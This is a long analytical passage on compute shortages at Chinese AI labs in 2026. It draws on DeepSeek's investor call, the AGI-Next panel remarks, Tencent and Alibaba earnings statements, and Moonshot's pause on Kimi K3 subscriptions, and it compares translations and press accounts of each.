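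In the best case, DeepSeek would end the year with 30 billion yuan that it had wanted to spend on chips but couldn't. That is 60% of the total, the same share that the hypothetical lab had left over. Liang said he didn't want to hold cash because money in the bank earned about 2% a year, while an Nvidia machine paid for itself in ten months. The ten-month figure assumes paying customers, so it doesn't apply to machines that DeepSeek would keep for research, but he clearly wasn't saving the money by choice. If the transcript is accurate, the unspent cash suggests that DeepSeek was short of chips rather than money.

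The limit depended partly on price. Liang said that chips were hard to find and expensive, and that DeepSeek had to make sure the price was reasonable. He was willing to pay more than the normal price, but not an extremely high one. He also mentioned in passing that DeepSeek could buy some "noncompliant" chips, as ChinaTalk translates it. Some of the chips he said DeepSeek "can't buy" were therefore chips it wouldn't buy at the price offered, and with a larger budget he might have been willing to pay more.

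Liang was describing a company that was growing very fast and wanted to grow faster. At $60,000 a chip, the reseller's price in the earlier example, 20 billion yuan would buy about 49,000 chips, more than twice as many as DeepSeek had in May.

### Too little money for the American frontier

Liang also said that DeepSeek could not afford to train a model the size of the world's largest even if it spent the entire 50 billion yuan round, which seems to conflict with his other claim about the money. He said those models had about 800 billion active parameters, while the largest Chinese ones had tens of billions. American labs don't publish such numbers, so the 800 billion is his own estimate.

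The editors guessed the key word in this passage. 李 and 温 print 训不起, "cannot afford to train", with the first character in quotation marks. Other copies have 叫不起, literally "cannot afford to call", which makes little sense here. "Train" is very likely right, and Yicai reads it the same way. But later in the transcript, Liang says that DeepSeek could train a model of that size if it insisted, but without doing enough research first. He seems to have meant that 50 billion yuan was too little to do it properly.

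His own figures support the weaker version. He thought the training run would take 50,000 GB300s, not counting research. If DeepSeek spent the whole $7.4 billion on them, it could pay $148,000 for each chip, including that chip's share of the servers, building and power supply. Liang didn't say what a GB300 would cost him, so the other prices in this table are illustrations. The last column adds 50,000 chips for experiments.

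| Cost per chip | 50,000 chips for training | Share of the round | Share with as many again for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $3.0 billion | 41% | 81% |
| $100,000 | $5.0 billion | 68% | 135% |
| $148,000 | $7.4 billion | 100% | 200% |

At the lower prices, the round would pay for the training cluster with money to spare. But DeepSeek would also have to buy chips for research, and the round would cover both only if chips were fairly cheap. DeepSeek would then have to run the model for customers. Liang said DeepSeek couldn't afford to use such a model even if it could assemble the machines. An investor on the call said that even in the US, an 800-billion model was hard to offer to the public because it cost so much to run.

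So chips were the binding constraint on DeepSeek as it was in May 2026, and more money would have helped it little. For a lab that wanted to match the largest American models, money would also have been a constraint, even without export controls. Liang gave both as reasons for China's lack of compute. He said the cards were not for sale in the country and Chinese companies invested much less capital than American ones ("we're far behind on capital investment", in Wu's translation). He added that salaries were a minor item by comparison, even the $100 million packages that American labs had offered star researchers.

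One investor said in a question that the global leaders in AI might each be investing on the scale of $100 billion. DeepSeek's round was about 7% of that, which at equal prices would buy about 7% of the compute, not far above Liang's one-twentieth. The comparison is crude, because the $100 billion was the investor's round number and would also pay for data centres that serve cloud customers. Still, a lack of capital alone could produce a gap in compute of roughly the size Liang described.

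### Why raise more?

*Anthropic's Mythos Spooked DeepSeek, Prompting Its $7.4 Billion Fundraising* (Yang, Liu and Osawa, 2026) reports that Liang's personal wealth was DeepSeek's only source of funding until about two months before the article appeared in late June. As the title suggests, Liang decided to raise outside money after seeing what Anthropic's new model could do. This fits the idea that he had enough money for the models DeepSeek was making, but not to compete with models like Mythos.

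DeepSeek raised the money partly to keep its staff, not only to buy chips. Liang told investors that the round had greatly reduced what he considered the company's biggest risk, losing its staff, because employees now held valuable stock options. An outside investment puts a price on such options more convincingly than a founder's own money does.

It might also explain why DeepSeek began to raise money again within weeks, even though Liang said it could not spend the money it already had. Fan and Li reported that the second round was meant to raise at least 10 billion yuan, at a valuation of at least 480 billion before the new money. DeepSeek had begun to prepare for a stock market listing and wanted to expand its computing capacity. Perhaps Liang expected chips to become easier to buy, or wanted cash ready for when a large batch came up for sale.

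The plan continued after the pause in July. In late August The Information, which Yang and colleagues write for, described a second round of 50 billion yuan and a possible listing in Shanghai in 2027. It put DeepSeek's annualised revenue at $400 million or more. Liang had told investors in May that $1 billion a year would cover all of the company's costs, so revenue was not yet enough to fund its research, let alone a much larger cluster. Two rounds of 50 billion yuan would come to about $14.8 billion. With that, DeepSeek could pay up to $148,000 each for 100,000 GB300s, half to train an 800-billion model and half for research, if it could find a seller.

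## What did leaders from Qwen, Tencent and Zhipu say in January 2026?

Four months before Liang's call with investors, leaders of other Chinese labs talked in public about the gap with the United States. They met in Beijing on 10 January 2026 at AGI-Next, a summit co-hosted by Tsinghua University and Zhipu, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. Nobody from DeepSeek attended. Tang Jie of Zhipu, Yang Zhilin of Moonshot and Lin Junyang of Alibaba's Qwen team gave talks. Tang and Lin then joined a panel with Yao Shunyu of Tencent, who took part remotely, and Yang Qiang, a computer scientist at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology.

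The record of these remarks is much more reliable than the leaked record of Liang's call, because the speakers made them in front of an audience and two Chinese outlets published transcripts. ChinaTalk translated about half of the transcript from Cyber Zen Heart, a technology blog. Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026) has an English version of the other transcript that reads like machine translation (Lin compares the two countries' "number of computers"). Geopolitechs' *A Conversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* translates the panel more loosely. The versions mostly agree, but a few differences affect what the speakers seem to think about chips.

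Most of the remarks about compute came in answer to the panel's last question. The moderator, Li Guangmi, asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years, and what would have to happen first. Li didn't mention chips, so the panellists who discussed them raised the subject themselves.

### Compute for customers and compute for research

Lin called the question dangerous, because speakers at such events are not supposed to be discouraging. He said the US might have 10 to 100 times as much compute as China. He added that OpenAI and other American labs put a huge amount of their compute into research for the next generation of models, while "just fulfilling delivery requirements already consumes the vast majority of our compute".

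Lin's figure of a 10- to 100-fold gap in compute is an outsider's estimate. He had just come back from the San Francisco Bay Area, but he gave no source and could not have seen OpenAI's accounts. The figure of one-twentieth of American compute that Liang reportedly gave investors in May falls within Lin's range. Li had said earlier in the panel that compute at the leading model companies grows about tenfold each year. At that rate, Lin's gap equals one to two years of growth.

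Lin knew far more about how Qwen used its own machines, and he complained that customers took most of the compute, leaving little for research. That makes the gap with American labs wider in research compute than in total compute. Suppose Qwen has 100 units of compute and uses 80 to serve customers, while an American lab has 1,000 units and uses half of them to serve customers. Qwen then has 20 units left for research and the American lab has 500, so a tenfold gap in total compute becomes a 25-fold gap in research compute.

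These percentages are invented, but they also illustrate what might relieve the shortage. If Alibaba received another 20 units and customer demand stayed the same, Qwen could double its research compute. If customers were queuing for capacity and Alibaba kept giving them 80%, research would get only 4 of the 20. Alibaba could also double Qwen's research compute without buying more chips, by cutting the compute it gives customers by a quarter. That would lose revenue and annoy customers, so Lin's team may have had no say in the matter. But his remark describes both a shortage of chips and a decision about how to divide them.

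Qwen works closely with Alibaba Cloud, whose customers want a wide range of models. Lin didn't say how much of the compute used for "delivery" went into running models for these customers and how much into training models they had asked for, but none of it was available for experiments that might fail.

Lin gave an older example of scarce research compute in his talk. Qwen had built its 1.8-billion-parameter model for internal experiments because it didn't have enough compute to run them all on the 7-billion-parameter version. The smaller model needs about a quarter of the compute for the same amount of text, by the usual rule of thumb. Labs everywhere test ideas on small models, but the example shows that Qwen was saving compute on experiments as early as 2023. A younger colleague persuaded Lin to release the model so that students with even less compute could finish their degrees.

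Lin saw some benefit in the shortage. He said rich labs waste chips on training runs that turn out to be useless, while poor ones have to design their algorithms and computing systems to work well together. He wondered whether the next model and the next chip could be designed together too, and described a missed chance to do so. In 2021 Alibaba's chip team asked him whether models would still be Transformers (the design behind nearly all large language models) in three years, the time a new chip would take. Lin replied that he didn't even know whether he would still be at Alibaba. Three years later he was still there and models were still Transformers, and he regretted not having pushed the chip team harder. US chip controls didn't cause that failure, since the first broad ones came a year after the conversation.

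The Reuters report of the summit, carried by TechCentral, quotes Lin as saying that "we" were "relatively strapped for cash". ChinaTalk translates the phrase as "relatively constrained", and Bloomberg, quoted in Business Today's *‘Stretched thin’* (2026), as "stretched thin". Even in the Reuters version, the rest of the sentence is about computing infrastructure, though "strapped for cash" makes Lin sound short of money. His description of Chinese researchers as "poor" may have encouraged that translation, but he meant that they were short of GPUs, the type of chip that Nvidia sells.

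According to Business Today's headline, Lin explained why US export controls give America an edge, but his answer, as translated, doesn't mention export controls. They are an obvious reason for Alibaba to have fewer chips than it wants, but so is American companies' much larger spending on data centres, and Lin didn't say which was the cause. In another answer, he said that reinforcement learning had not yet had enough compute because of an infrastructure bottleneck, which Geopolitechs' translation calls "global".

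### Twenty per cent, or less

Li pressed Lin for a number. In ChinaTalk's version, Lin said, "I think it's 20%," and added that this was already very optimistic. Geopolitechs also gives 20%, and Wallstreetcn gives "about 20%."

Most of the press reported a slightly lower figure. Business Today, citing Bloomberg, gave "less than 20%", as did The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. CNN's Liu, in *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*, directly quoted Lin as saying "Below 20 percent", followed by his comment that 20 percent is very optimistic. Perhaps Lin said something like "20% or below" and the transcribers or translators shortened it. The difference matters little, since Lin called 20% very optimistic and so presumably thinks the true odds are lower.

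The reports made more serious changes to what was being forecast and who forecast it. Li had asked about the leading AI company, regardless of how it took the lead. Business Today reported Lin's figure as the odds that a Chinese company would leapfrog OpenAI or Anthropic "through fundamental breakthroughs", which is a narrower outcome and should be less likely. OODA Loop's *China AI has ‘less than 20%’ chance to exceed US* correctly credits the figure to an Alibaba scientist, but eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* attributes it to researchers at the summit generally. Wallstreetcn's introduction even calls it an industry consensus about new paradigms, meaning new basic approaches to building AI, although in the text below it, the first panellist to answer the question gives the opposite view.

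### Lithography and the shortage of risk-takers

That panellist, Yao, had worked at OpenAI before joining Tencent. He thought the probability was "actually quite high". He said Chinese teams could quickly copy whatever anyone discovered and often improve on it, as they had in manufacturing and electric vehicles.

The first of several conditions Yao named was whether China could make a breakthrough in lithography, the process that uses light to print circuits on silicon. He asked whether China could solve the problem "if compute ultimately becomes the bottleneck." He said China already had plenty of electricity and infrastructure but lacked a mature software ecosystem and production capacity, especially lithography machines. He was talking about making chips in China, which would not increase Tencent's chip supply that year, and he did not say whether Tencent had enough.

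China can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme-ultraviolet light. Reuters reported in December that China had completed a working prototype of one, but that it might not produce working chips until 2030. Li's question covered 2029 to 2031, so even if all went well, a Chinese machine would come into use near the end of that period. Yao must therefore have expected Chinese chipmakers to use older equipment, or thought a Chinese company could take the lead with fewer chips. He did say that Chinese teams could do better in some areas with very few GPUs once someone else had established an approach.

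His second condition was a better market for selling AI to businesses, since American customers were more willing to pay. He considered a third condition, which was cultural, more important than both. He said China had many talented people, but perhaps not enough who would take big risks on unproven ideas, and that whether it could lead a new paradigm "may be the core issue". When Li asked which company would most likely lead a new paradigm in 2027, Yao picked OpenAI.

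Yao's job may have made him less worried about compute than Lin was. He said that most people don't need a very strong model most of the time, and that more information about the user can often improve a consumer product more than a stronger model can. If someone asks what to eat today, for example, information about the weather and their spouse's tastes helps. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, has plenty of such information. Yao also said that business customers wanted the strongest model available and that larger training runs still made models more useful to them, but Tencent's strength was in consumer products.

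Reuters described the lack of advanced chipmaking machines as the "main technical hurdle". That is defensible if "technical" excludes markets and culture, but the report left out the condition Yao thought more important. The Decoder repeated the phrase and also presented three to five years, the period in Li's question, as Yao's own timetable for catching up. Liu's analysis for CNN was closer to what Yao had said, and ended with the shortage of risk-takers, which Liu called the bigger challenge for Yao.

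### The gap that open models hide

Tang made his best-known remark in his talk, before the panel. He said the gap between Chinese and American models "might still be widening", in ChinaTalk's translation, because American models were mostly closed. Some people might think from China's recent releases that its models had overtaken America's, he said. Chinese developers felt good about releasing open models, but the gap had not narrowed as they imagined.

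Tang had just shown a ranking of open models, which anyone can download and run, and Chinese models took nearly all of the top five places. The strongest American models weren't in the ranking because they were closed, meaning that companies kept them on their own servers and sold access to them. A Chinese lab could therefore rise from fifth to first among open models while falling further behind the best closed ones.

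Tang's "because" is a little strange, since keeping a model closed doesn't make it better. He may have meant only that closed models make the gap hard to see, or that Chinese labs learn less from competitors that don't publish their work, which would be an actual cause. Wallstreetcn's version has no "because". Tang instead warns that progress in open models easily leads to optimism, then says that the gap could be widening.

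He did not blame chips in either version. He said the next steps were to give models better senses and memory and to work on reflection and self-awareness. He planned to continue scaling in 2026 but thought it was the lazy approach.

On the panel, Tang said that more scaling would bring gains, but that a lab might spend "one or two billion" and get very little in return. He proposed measuring "intelligence efficiency", a model's improvement per unit of investment. He based his argument on diminishing returns, which also affect labs with plenty of chips, though labs short of chips have a strong reason to care about efficiency.

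The only GPU shortage Tang described at any length was at universities, and he said it was easing. Companies used to have ten thousand GPUs when a university had one or none, he said, but many universities now had a lot of them, and the difference was perhaps tenfold. He gave this as a reason to expect new ideas from academia in 2026.

Translations of one line in Tang's closing remarks differ. According to ChinaTalk, Tang said that Lin was "still tied up with delivery work", and that the government could help by giving people like Lin more time for innovation. In Geopolitechs' translation, compute is tied up in delivery, which would mean that Tang was supporting Lin's complaint. ChinaTalk's reading is more likely to be right, because Tang went on to ask for time rather than chips. Wallstreetcn's garbled version also has him asking for more time for Lin.

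*AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (Du, 2026), a report for the Chinese business publication Caixin, kept Tang's comparison with closed American models and did not link it to chips. Other journalists put Tang's warning next to Lin's. Liu introduced it with "Lin was not alone", just after mentioning experts who blamed restricted access to chips and limited capital. The Decoder followed it with a paragraph on computing capacity and export controls. It also said that recent open-source releases suggested the gap was not widening, although Tang had warned against drawing that conclusion from them.

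### Half the text for the same result

Yang Zhilin of Moonshot was not on the panel but gave a talk. He described training as a way to turn energy into intelligence, and said that better methods or better chips would each produce more intelligence. He spent most of the talk on methods. He worried about data as a limit, because the supply of high-quality text was growing more slowly than models were improving.

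Moonshot had therefore tried to make its models learn more from each token. Its main example was Muon, an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training). Yang said that a model trained with Muon could predict text as accurately as one trained with Adam, the usual optimiser for the previous ten years, using half as many tokens. After fixing instability in large training runs, Moonshot used Muon to train Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, on 15 trillion tokens.

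Yang presented this as a way to save text, but it also saves compute, because training a model of the same size on half the text takes half the compute. He preferred to use all the text he had and get a better model. The twofold gain matches the gap in data efficiency that Liang estimated in 2024, although American labs can use Muon too. Wallstreetcn wrote in its list of key points that the technique raises the ceiling on intelligence "under limited computing power", but in the talk printed below the list, the ceiling comes from a limited number of tokens.

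He also described Kimi Linear, a design that changes how a model relates each word to the text before it. On a million tokens of text, it could run 6 to 10 times as fast as the standard design. That would reduce the inference compute needed for agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own.

Yang said Moonshot would continue to scale up, but that this was "not just about adding computing power". It also required better data and what he called taste, meaning the developers' judgement about how a good AI should behave.

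### How far the speakers agreed

Lin was the only one who said that a lack of compute was already limiting his own lab's research. In the translation, no other panellist disputes his estimate of the American lead, and Yao agreed that China had to get better at making chips. But Lin put China's odds at 20% at best, while Yao thought they were quite high. Lin attributed the low odds not only to compute but also to "many historical factors", and said that rich people in China preferred safe investments to the kind of risks that Americans had taken on early electric cars.

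The summit is therefore good evidence of a compute shortage at Qwen but weak evidence of one at the other labs. It doesn't show that those labs had enough compute, either. Li asked about products, new paradigms, agents and China's prospects, and a speaker could answer all of these honestly without discussing the company's chip supply. Zhipu had also listed its shares in Hong Kong that week, so its founder had a reason not to volunteer that the company lacked something essential.

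Journalists reported more agreement than this. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) reported that officials from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu all cautioned that the sector was too stretched and lacked resources. Business Today wrote that Lin's peers at Tencent and Zhipu reportedly shared his view. On the same day as Semafor's story, TechCentral ran the Reuters report under a headline about China closing in on the US lead. Both headlines had some basis in the speakers' remarks, since Tang had warned of a widening gap and Yao was optimistic.

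Li, the panel's moderator, made the most direct appeal for compute. Closing the panel, Li called for more resources, capital and compute for China's AI industry, so that young researchers could use GPUs for perhaps three to five years. With luck, Li said, China would then have several researchers of its own to match Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. Li did not say whether money or compute was harder to get.

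## What have Tencent and Alibaba told their shareholders about chips?

Alibaba researcher Lin Junyang complained at a conference in January 2026 about how little compute was left for research at Qwen. Alibaba and Tencent also discuss chips with their shareholders every quarter. Between May 2025 and November 2026, Tencent's management went from saying it had enough chips to train its models to saying that US restrictions would delay its next model. For most of that period, Alibaba's management said it couldn't install servers as fast as customers ordered capacity.

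### Liability and reassurance

Alibaba's shares trade in New York as well as Hong Kong. Under US securities law, investors can sue over a false or misleading statement that matters to the share price if the person who made it knew it was false or was reckless about the truth. Tencent's main listing is in Hong Kong, where the Securities and Futures Ordinance also penalises false or misleading information that is likely to make people trade. Lin took much less legal risk by guessing at a conference how much compute the US has.

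Companies have more legal protection when they make forecasts. US companies and foreign companies listed in the US have a defence if they attach meaningful warnings to them. Tencent attaches warnings too, and its *2026 Second Quarter Results Presentation* (2026) states that its forecasts rest on the information available at the time and that the company doesn't promise to update them. Tencent's auditor reviews the quarterly financial information, though less thoroughly than in a full audit. An executive's remark about what the company spent or lacks today is therefore better evidence than a prediction that Chinese chips will catch up by 2028.

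Executives who are liable for what they tell shareholders can still choose which truths to emphasise. One who says "we have enough chips" may be right about training but leave out cloud customers. Executives want to reassure shareholders that growth will continue, but they also have a reason to cite a chip shortage, because it sounds better than weak demand as an explanation for slow cloud growth.

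### Tencent's seven quarters

| Results for | Capex, billion yuan | What management said about chips |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | about 26 | Its stockpile would last for several more generations of models |
| April–June 2025 | 19 | It had enough for training |
| July–September 2025 | 13 | Chip availability would keep the year's capex below guidance |
| October–December 2025 | about 17 | Export restrictions had constrained spending in 2025 |
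| January–March 2026 | 32 | The cloud business had long lacked GPUs |
| April–June 2026 | 53 | The cloud business still had capacity constraints |
| July–September 2026 | 81 | New US restrictions would delay the next model |

The two figures marked "about" are calculated from growth rates that Tencent gave later, and they exclude a small amount of non-operating capex. Tencent reports its results about six weeks after each quarter ends, except for the fourth quarter, which it reports in March.

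In March 2025 Tencent planned to spend a low-teens percentage of that year's revenue on capital expenditure. In May, a month after Washington told Nvidia that its H20 chip needed an export licence, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the company had a strong stockpile of high-end chips and should be able to train several more generations of models with it. He argued that labs no longer had to keep enlarging their training clusters, because they could get good results from smaller ones and from more work after pre-training.

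Tencent's management repeated in August that it had enough chips to train and upgrade models, and various options for inference, according to GMT8 Press' *Tencent (00700) Q2 earnings call*. Tencent was also cautious about importing chips. Its capex had fallen to 19 billion yuan. GuruFocus' *Tencent Just Crushed Earnings* interpreted the drop as restraint, citing Lau's promise not to burn capital on vanity metrics.

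In November 2025 Tencent's management gave a different explanation, saying that capex for the year would fall short of guidance because of the availability of AI chips. It denied that its AI strategy had changed. By then Tencent had spent roughly 58 billion yuan in nine months, or 10.5% of its revenue. In March 2026 it was more specific, saying that chip export restrictions had constrained its 2025 spending plans, according to KrASIA's *Tencent’s AI push gets harder to price after muted first quarter*.

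Tencent could have had enough chips for training but too few for everything else. It could also have had enough for training because the models it was then training were not at the frontier and didn't involve very large training runs. Lau said in May 2026 that Tencent had completely overhauled its model team over the previous six months and that the next step was to scale up.

It is harder to tell how much of the 2025 shortfall came from US rules. The timing fits the H20 licence requirement, since capex fell by half between the first quarter and the third. But the US government was issuing H20 licences again by August, and Tencent's caution about imports may also have kept spending down.

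The shortage was clearest in Tencent's cloud business. In May 2026 James Mitchell, the chief strategy officer, said that Tencent Cloud had long lacked enough GPUs to meet outside customers' demand and had lost revenue and market share as a result. According to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s First-Quarter Profit Jumps 21% as Capex Tops USD4.4 Billion*, he added that the company had not actively rented out its GPUs, so that its own teams would have enough. Alibaba, by contrast, gave customers priority over its own teams, according to Lin.

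Tencent expected Chinese suppliers to ease the problem. Dolphin Research's *Tencent (Trans)* (2026), a summary of the same call, attributes the sharp rise in capex expected in the second half of the year to the arrival of more Chinese-designed AI chips. Capex began to rise before then. In August, Mitchell said in Tencent's *Q2 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) that the cloud business was "still working through capacity constraints", although its revenue growth had accelerated from the high teens to the low 20s in percent. Three months later, in its third-quarter results announcement, Tencent attributed a further acceleration partly to its decision to allot more compute to GPU rental and to selling access to models.

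### Tencent after the November rule

Tencent held its next call on 18 November 2026, two days after Washington released its rule on renting chips abroad. The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil (박, 2026, *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*). It conditionally exempts the commercial recommendation systems that online shops and social media use. The exemption could cover some of the computing behind Tencent's advertising and Alibaba's shopping sites, but it doesn't help either company train a language model.

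Lau called the restrictions "unfortunate" and said that the next version of Hunyuan, Tencent's main model, would take longer to train. "It sets everyone back in China," he said (Ganglani, 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). He explained that less advanced compute was now available to Chinese companies overseas, whether they rented it or built it. Tencent had released its latest model, Hy4, earlier that month and had published no deadline for the next one, so he was not admitting that it would miss one. Still, a president gains little with shareholders by announcing a delay, and this is Tencent's most direct statement that US rules limit its training.

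On the same call, Mitchell said that the cloud business saw no impact because it mainly ran inference, for which Tencent needed a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* reports his other reason, that Chinese chips could now produce far more tokens than Tencent had expected a year before, especially with efficient models such as Hy4 flash. Six months before the call, he had said that the cloud business was losing revenue for lack of GPUs. The improvement is plausible given the better output from Chinese chips and the roughly 134 billion yuan Tencent spent on capex in the two quarters between. But "no impact" is also what cloud customers and shareholders would most have wanted to hear that week, and it covers only the part of the business that least needs the most advanced chips.

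### Alibaba's orders and servers

Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would invest at least 380 billion yuan in AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, more than it had spent on them in the previous ten. A month later its chairman, Joe Tsai, told an investment conference in Hong Kong that he saw the beginnings of a bubble in data centres, especially in the United States, where companies were building them before securing customers.

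Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that the company would add to the 380 billion, but gave no new total. On the November call he said that Alibaba couldn't add servers fast enough to keep up with customers' orders, and that 380 billion might be too small. He described a worldwide shortage affecting chip factories, memory, storage and ordinary processors, which he expected to last two or three years.

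Alibaba's capex since then is consistent with a company in a hurry. Its original plan of 380 billion yuan over three years averages about 32 billion a quarter, almost exactly what it spent in July to September 2025. *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) gives 67.8 billion for April to June 2026 and 50.5 billion for the next quarter. Alibaba spent 31% of the original three-year total in those six months.

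In September 2026 Alibaba set a target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity worldwide by 2032, according to China Daily's *Alibaba targets 20 GW of global data-center capacity by 2032* (2026). On 19 November, Wu said that policies on computing power had changed greatly in various regions of the world and that, on a preliminary assessment, both the target and capital spending might come down. TMTPost's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调* adds that Alibaba would invest more actively in Chinese computing power and its supply chain.

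Reports of the call differ on how the new rule affects Alibaba's forecast for cloud growth. According to Ganglani and 饶, Wu's estimate that cloud revenue will grow 30% to 45% next year takes the rule into account. That would be a marked slowdown, since cloud revenue had just grown by 53%. But Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* says the target "remains" 30% to 45%, which would mean Alibaba already expected slower growth before the rule came out. Ganglani and Yicai Global both report that Alibaba expects growth to return to 50% or more in 2028, when it also expects to have many more chips from T-Head, its chip unit.

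Wu's confidence in T-Head deserves more caution than anything else on the call. Ganglani quotes him as saying that its current chips "are already capable of fully supporting" the training of very large models. Yicai Global reports that Alibaba is using them to train the next Qwen and expects them to fully support training on the largest scale by the first quarter of 2027. The two accounts differ by only a few months, but the law treats a claim about the present differently from a forecast. Alibaba also plans to list T-Head in Hong Kong, so Wu was praising a company whose shares Alibaba wants investors to buy.

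Wu said it was too early to know how the restrictions would affect Qwen. He said Alibaba would give its own model teams and a few close partners priority for T-Head's best chips, and would buy other types of chips for inference, including some from other Chinese suppliers. If Alibaba does this, it would address Lin's complaint.

### US rules and world prices

Tencent has blamed US restrictions more often than Alibaba has, both for its 2025 spending and for its next model. When Tencent's Mitchell described the GPU shortage in May 2026, he didn't name a cause in Yicai Global's account, but he expected Chinese chips to relieve it, which suggests that Nvidia's were hard to get. Alibaba's Wu complained about global supply in November 2025 and turned to government policy a year later, after the new rule.

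High prices affect companies everywhere. Alibaba attributed its 60% rise in capex partly to more expensive chip components, along with faster expansion, increased purchases of ordinary processors for AI agents, and the timing of purchases, according to Eastmoney's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026). If prices had risen by a hypothetical 20%, a 60% increase in spending would have bought only a third more equipment. Lau expects equipment prices to stay high through 2027 and fall substantially in 2028. He also said that computing efficiency in training and inference was doubling every year. A company that believes both has a reason to delay some purchases regardless of US policy.

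The causes overlap in places. US controls on high-bandwidth memory are partly responsible for any memory shortage in China. The November rule also tightens the licence review for factories and packaging firms, to stop Chinese chip designers, which include T-Head, from getting around the controls through plants in other countries. Wu's expectation of plentiful chips in 2028 therefore depends partly on where T-Head has its chips made and whether those suppliers can still serve it.

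### Raising money while short of chips

In August 2026 Alibaba sold HK$80 billion of new shares and said it would use all of the money for AI, mainly infrastructure. It was the company's first such sale since it listed in Hong Kong, according to Huxiu's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026). At first, the sale seems strange if the limit is chips rather than money, because selling new shares dilutes the existing owners and few boards would do it just to hold the cash.

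The sale brought in roughly 69 billion yuan, about as much as Alibaba had spent on capex in April to June alone. In the next quarter Alibaba's free cash flow, the cash left after capex, was negative 34.5 billion yuan. So by the second half of 2026 Alibaba had to think about money. It must also have expected to find enough to buy. Besides Nvidia chips, the money pays for data centres, ordinary processors and the expansion of T-Head's production. That expansion takes a year or more to yield AI chips, so Alibaba could be short of chips and still need money to get more of them later.

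Wu's remarks in November are better evidence that supply limits Alibaba. Three months after raising the money, and with customers still asking for capacity, he said that Alibaba might spend less than planned because governments had changed their rules. If money were the only limit, tighter chip rules would not reduce its spending. The evidence would be stronger if Alibaba had made the cut, but so far Wu has said only that it may, and an investor worried about cash outflows might welcome a cut. According to 饶 and TMTPost, he also said that 2027 and the first half of 2028 would be Alibaba's largest period of sustained investment, but Yicai Global reported him as saying that the heaviest period was ending.

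Money was clearly not the limit for Tencent until the spring of 2026. Tencent's *TCEHY Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) records that the company had 146.9 billion yuan more in cash than it owed at the end of March, and had spent 7.9 billion yuan in three months buying back its own shares. Dolphin Research reports that management was selling investments faster to pay for more buybacks. Mitchell reported a long-standing lack of GPUs at Tencent for the same quarter. Such spending on buybacks during a GPU shortage would be expected of a company limited by supply, as would the 30 billion yuan that Liang Wenfeng reportedly expected to have left over.

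Tencent's free cash flow has since turned negative, falling from 56.7 billion yuan in the first quarter to minus 13.8 billion in the second. In the third, its capex exceeded the total for 2025 and its adjusted profit fell by 6%, which Caixin's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026) links to AI spending. Capex may overstate how many chips Tencent received, because Mitchell said that prepayments on long-term contracts had made cash payments abnormally high in both quarters. Even so, capex grew sixfold in a year, which means Tencent found a lot of hardware to order. Lau told shareholders in August that the risk was limited because Tencent could, in the worst case, rent the machines out and recover their cost, but this holds only as long as other companies remain short of compute.

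## What have Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax said about their own shortages?

Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax have neither Tencent's profits nor Alibaba's cloud business, and they rent most of their compute. The shortages they have described are mostly of compute for serving users. The main exception is MiniMax, which was the last of the three to speak about a shortage.

| Date | Company and audience | What it said | Cause it gave |
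|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Moonshot, to users | It was sorry for an outage and was adding capacity | A rush of users |
| January 2025 | Zhipu, to the public | US trade restrictions would not significantly affect it | – |
| November 2025 | Moonshot's founders, to Reddit users | It trained on fewer and weaker chips than US labs | None |
| January 2026 | Zhipu, to users | It would limit sales of its coding subscription | Slow service at peak times |
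| February 2026 | Zhipu, to users | The subscription would cost at least 30% more | Rapid growth in users |
| July 2026 | Moonshot, to users | It would sell no new Kimi subscriptions for now | Demand far above its forecast |
| December 2026 | MiniMax, to developers and partners | A lack of compute held back its M4 model | Partly, scarce memory in China |

### The pause on Kimi K3 subscriptions

Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 17 July 2026. Two days later it stopped selling new subscriptions. In an English statement on X, the company said demand had "pushed close to the limits of our current capacity" and added, "Our GPUs are feeling it" (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). Moonshot promised to add capacity as fast as it could and to reopen subscriptions in batches.

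In a more formal notice, Moonshot told Kimi users that requests in the first 48 hours had far exceeded its projections and that it would reserve all available compute for existing subscribers, according to TechNode's *Kimi K3 overwhelms capacity just days after launch, suspends new consumer subscriptions* (2026). Moonshot paused only new consumer subscriptions. Caixin's *Tech Brief (Jul. 20)* (2026) called the situation an unexpected shortage of computing power.

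Moonshot said only that it was close to its capacity limit, but Caixin's *Kimi K3 Demand Surge Forces Moonshot AI to Pause Sign-Ups* (2026) reported that demand had overwhelmed its capacity. Moonshot had exceeded its limit once before, in March 2024, when Kimi's service failed for at least two days as new users rushed to try it, according to Jiang's *Outage hits Chinese chatbot of tech unicorn Moonshot AI*. In 2026, Moonshot paused sign-ups before another such outage could happen.

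Moonshot had finished training K3, so it lacked inference compute that weekend. American labs run short of it too. OpenAI stopped selling new ChatGPT Plus subscriptions in November 2023 for the same reason, and in March 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced limits on image generation because "our GPUs are melting". OpenAI ran short even though it could legally buy any chip Nvidia sold, so the Kimi pause is not in itself evidence that export controls hurt Moonshot. The controls are more likely to prolong such a shortage, because they make it harder to find more machines.

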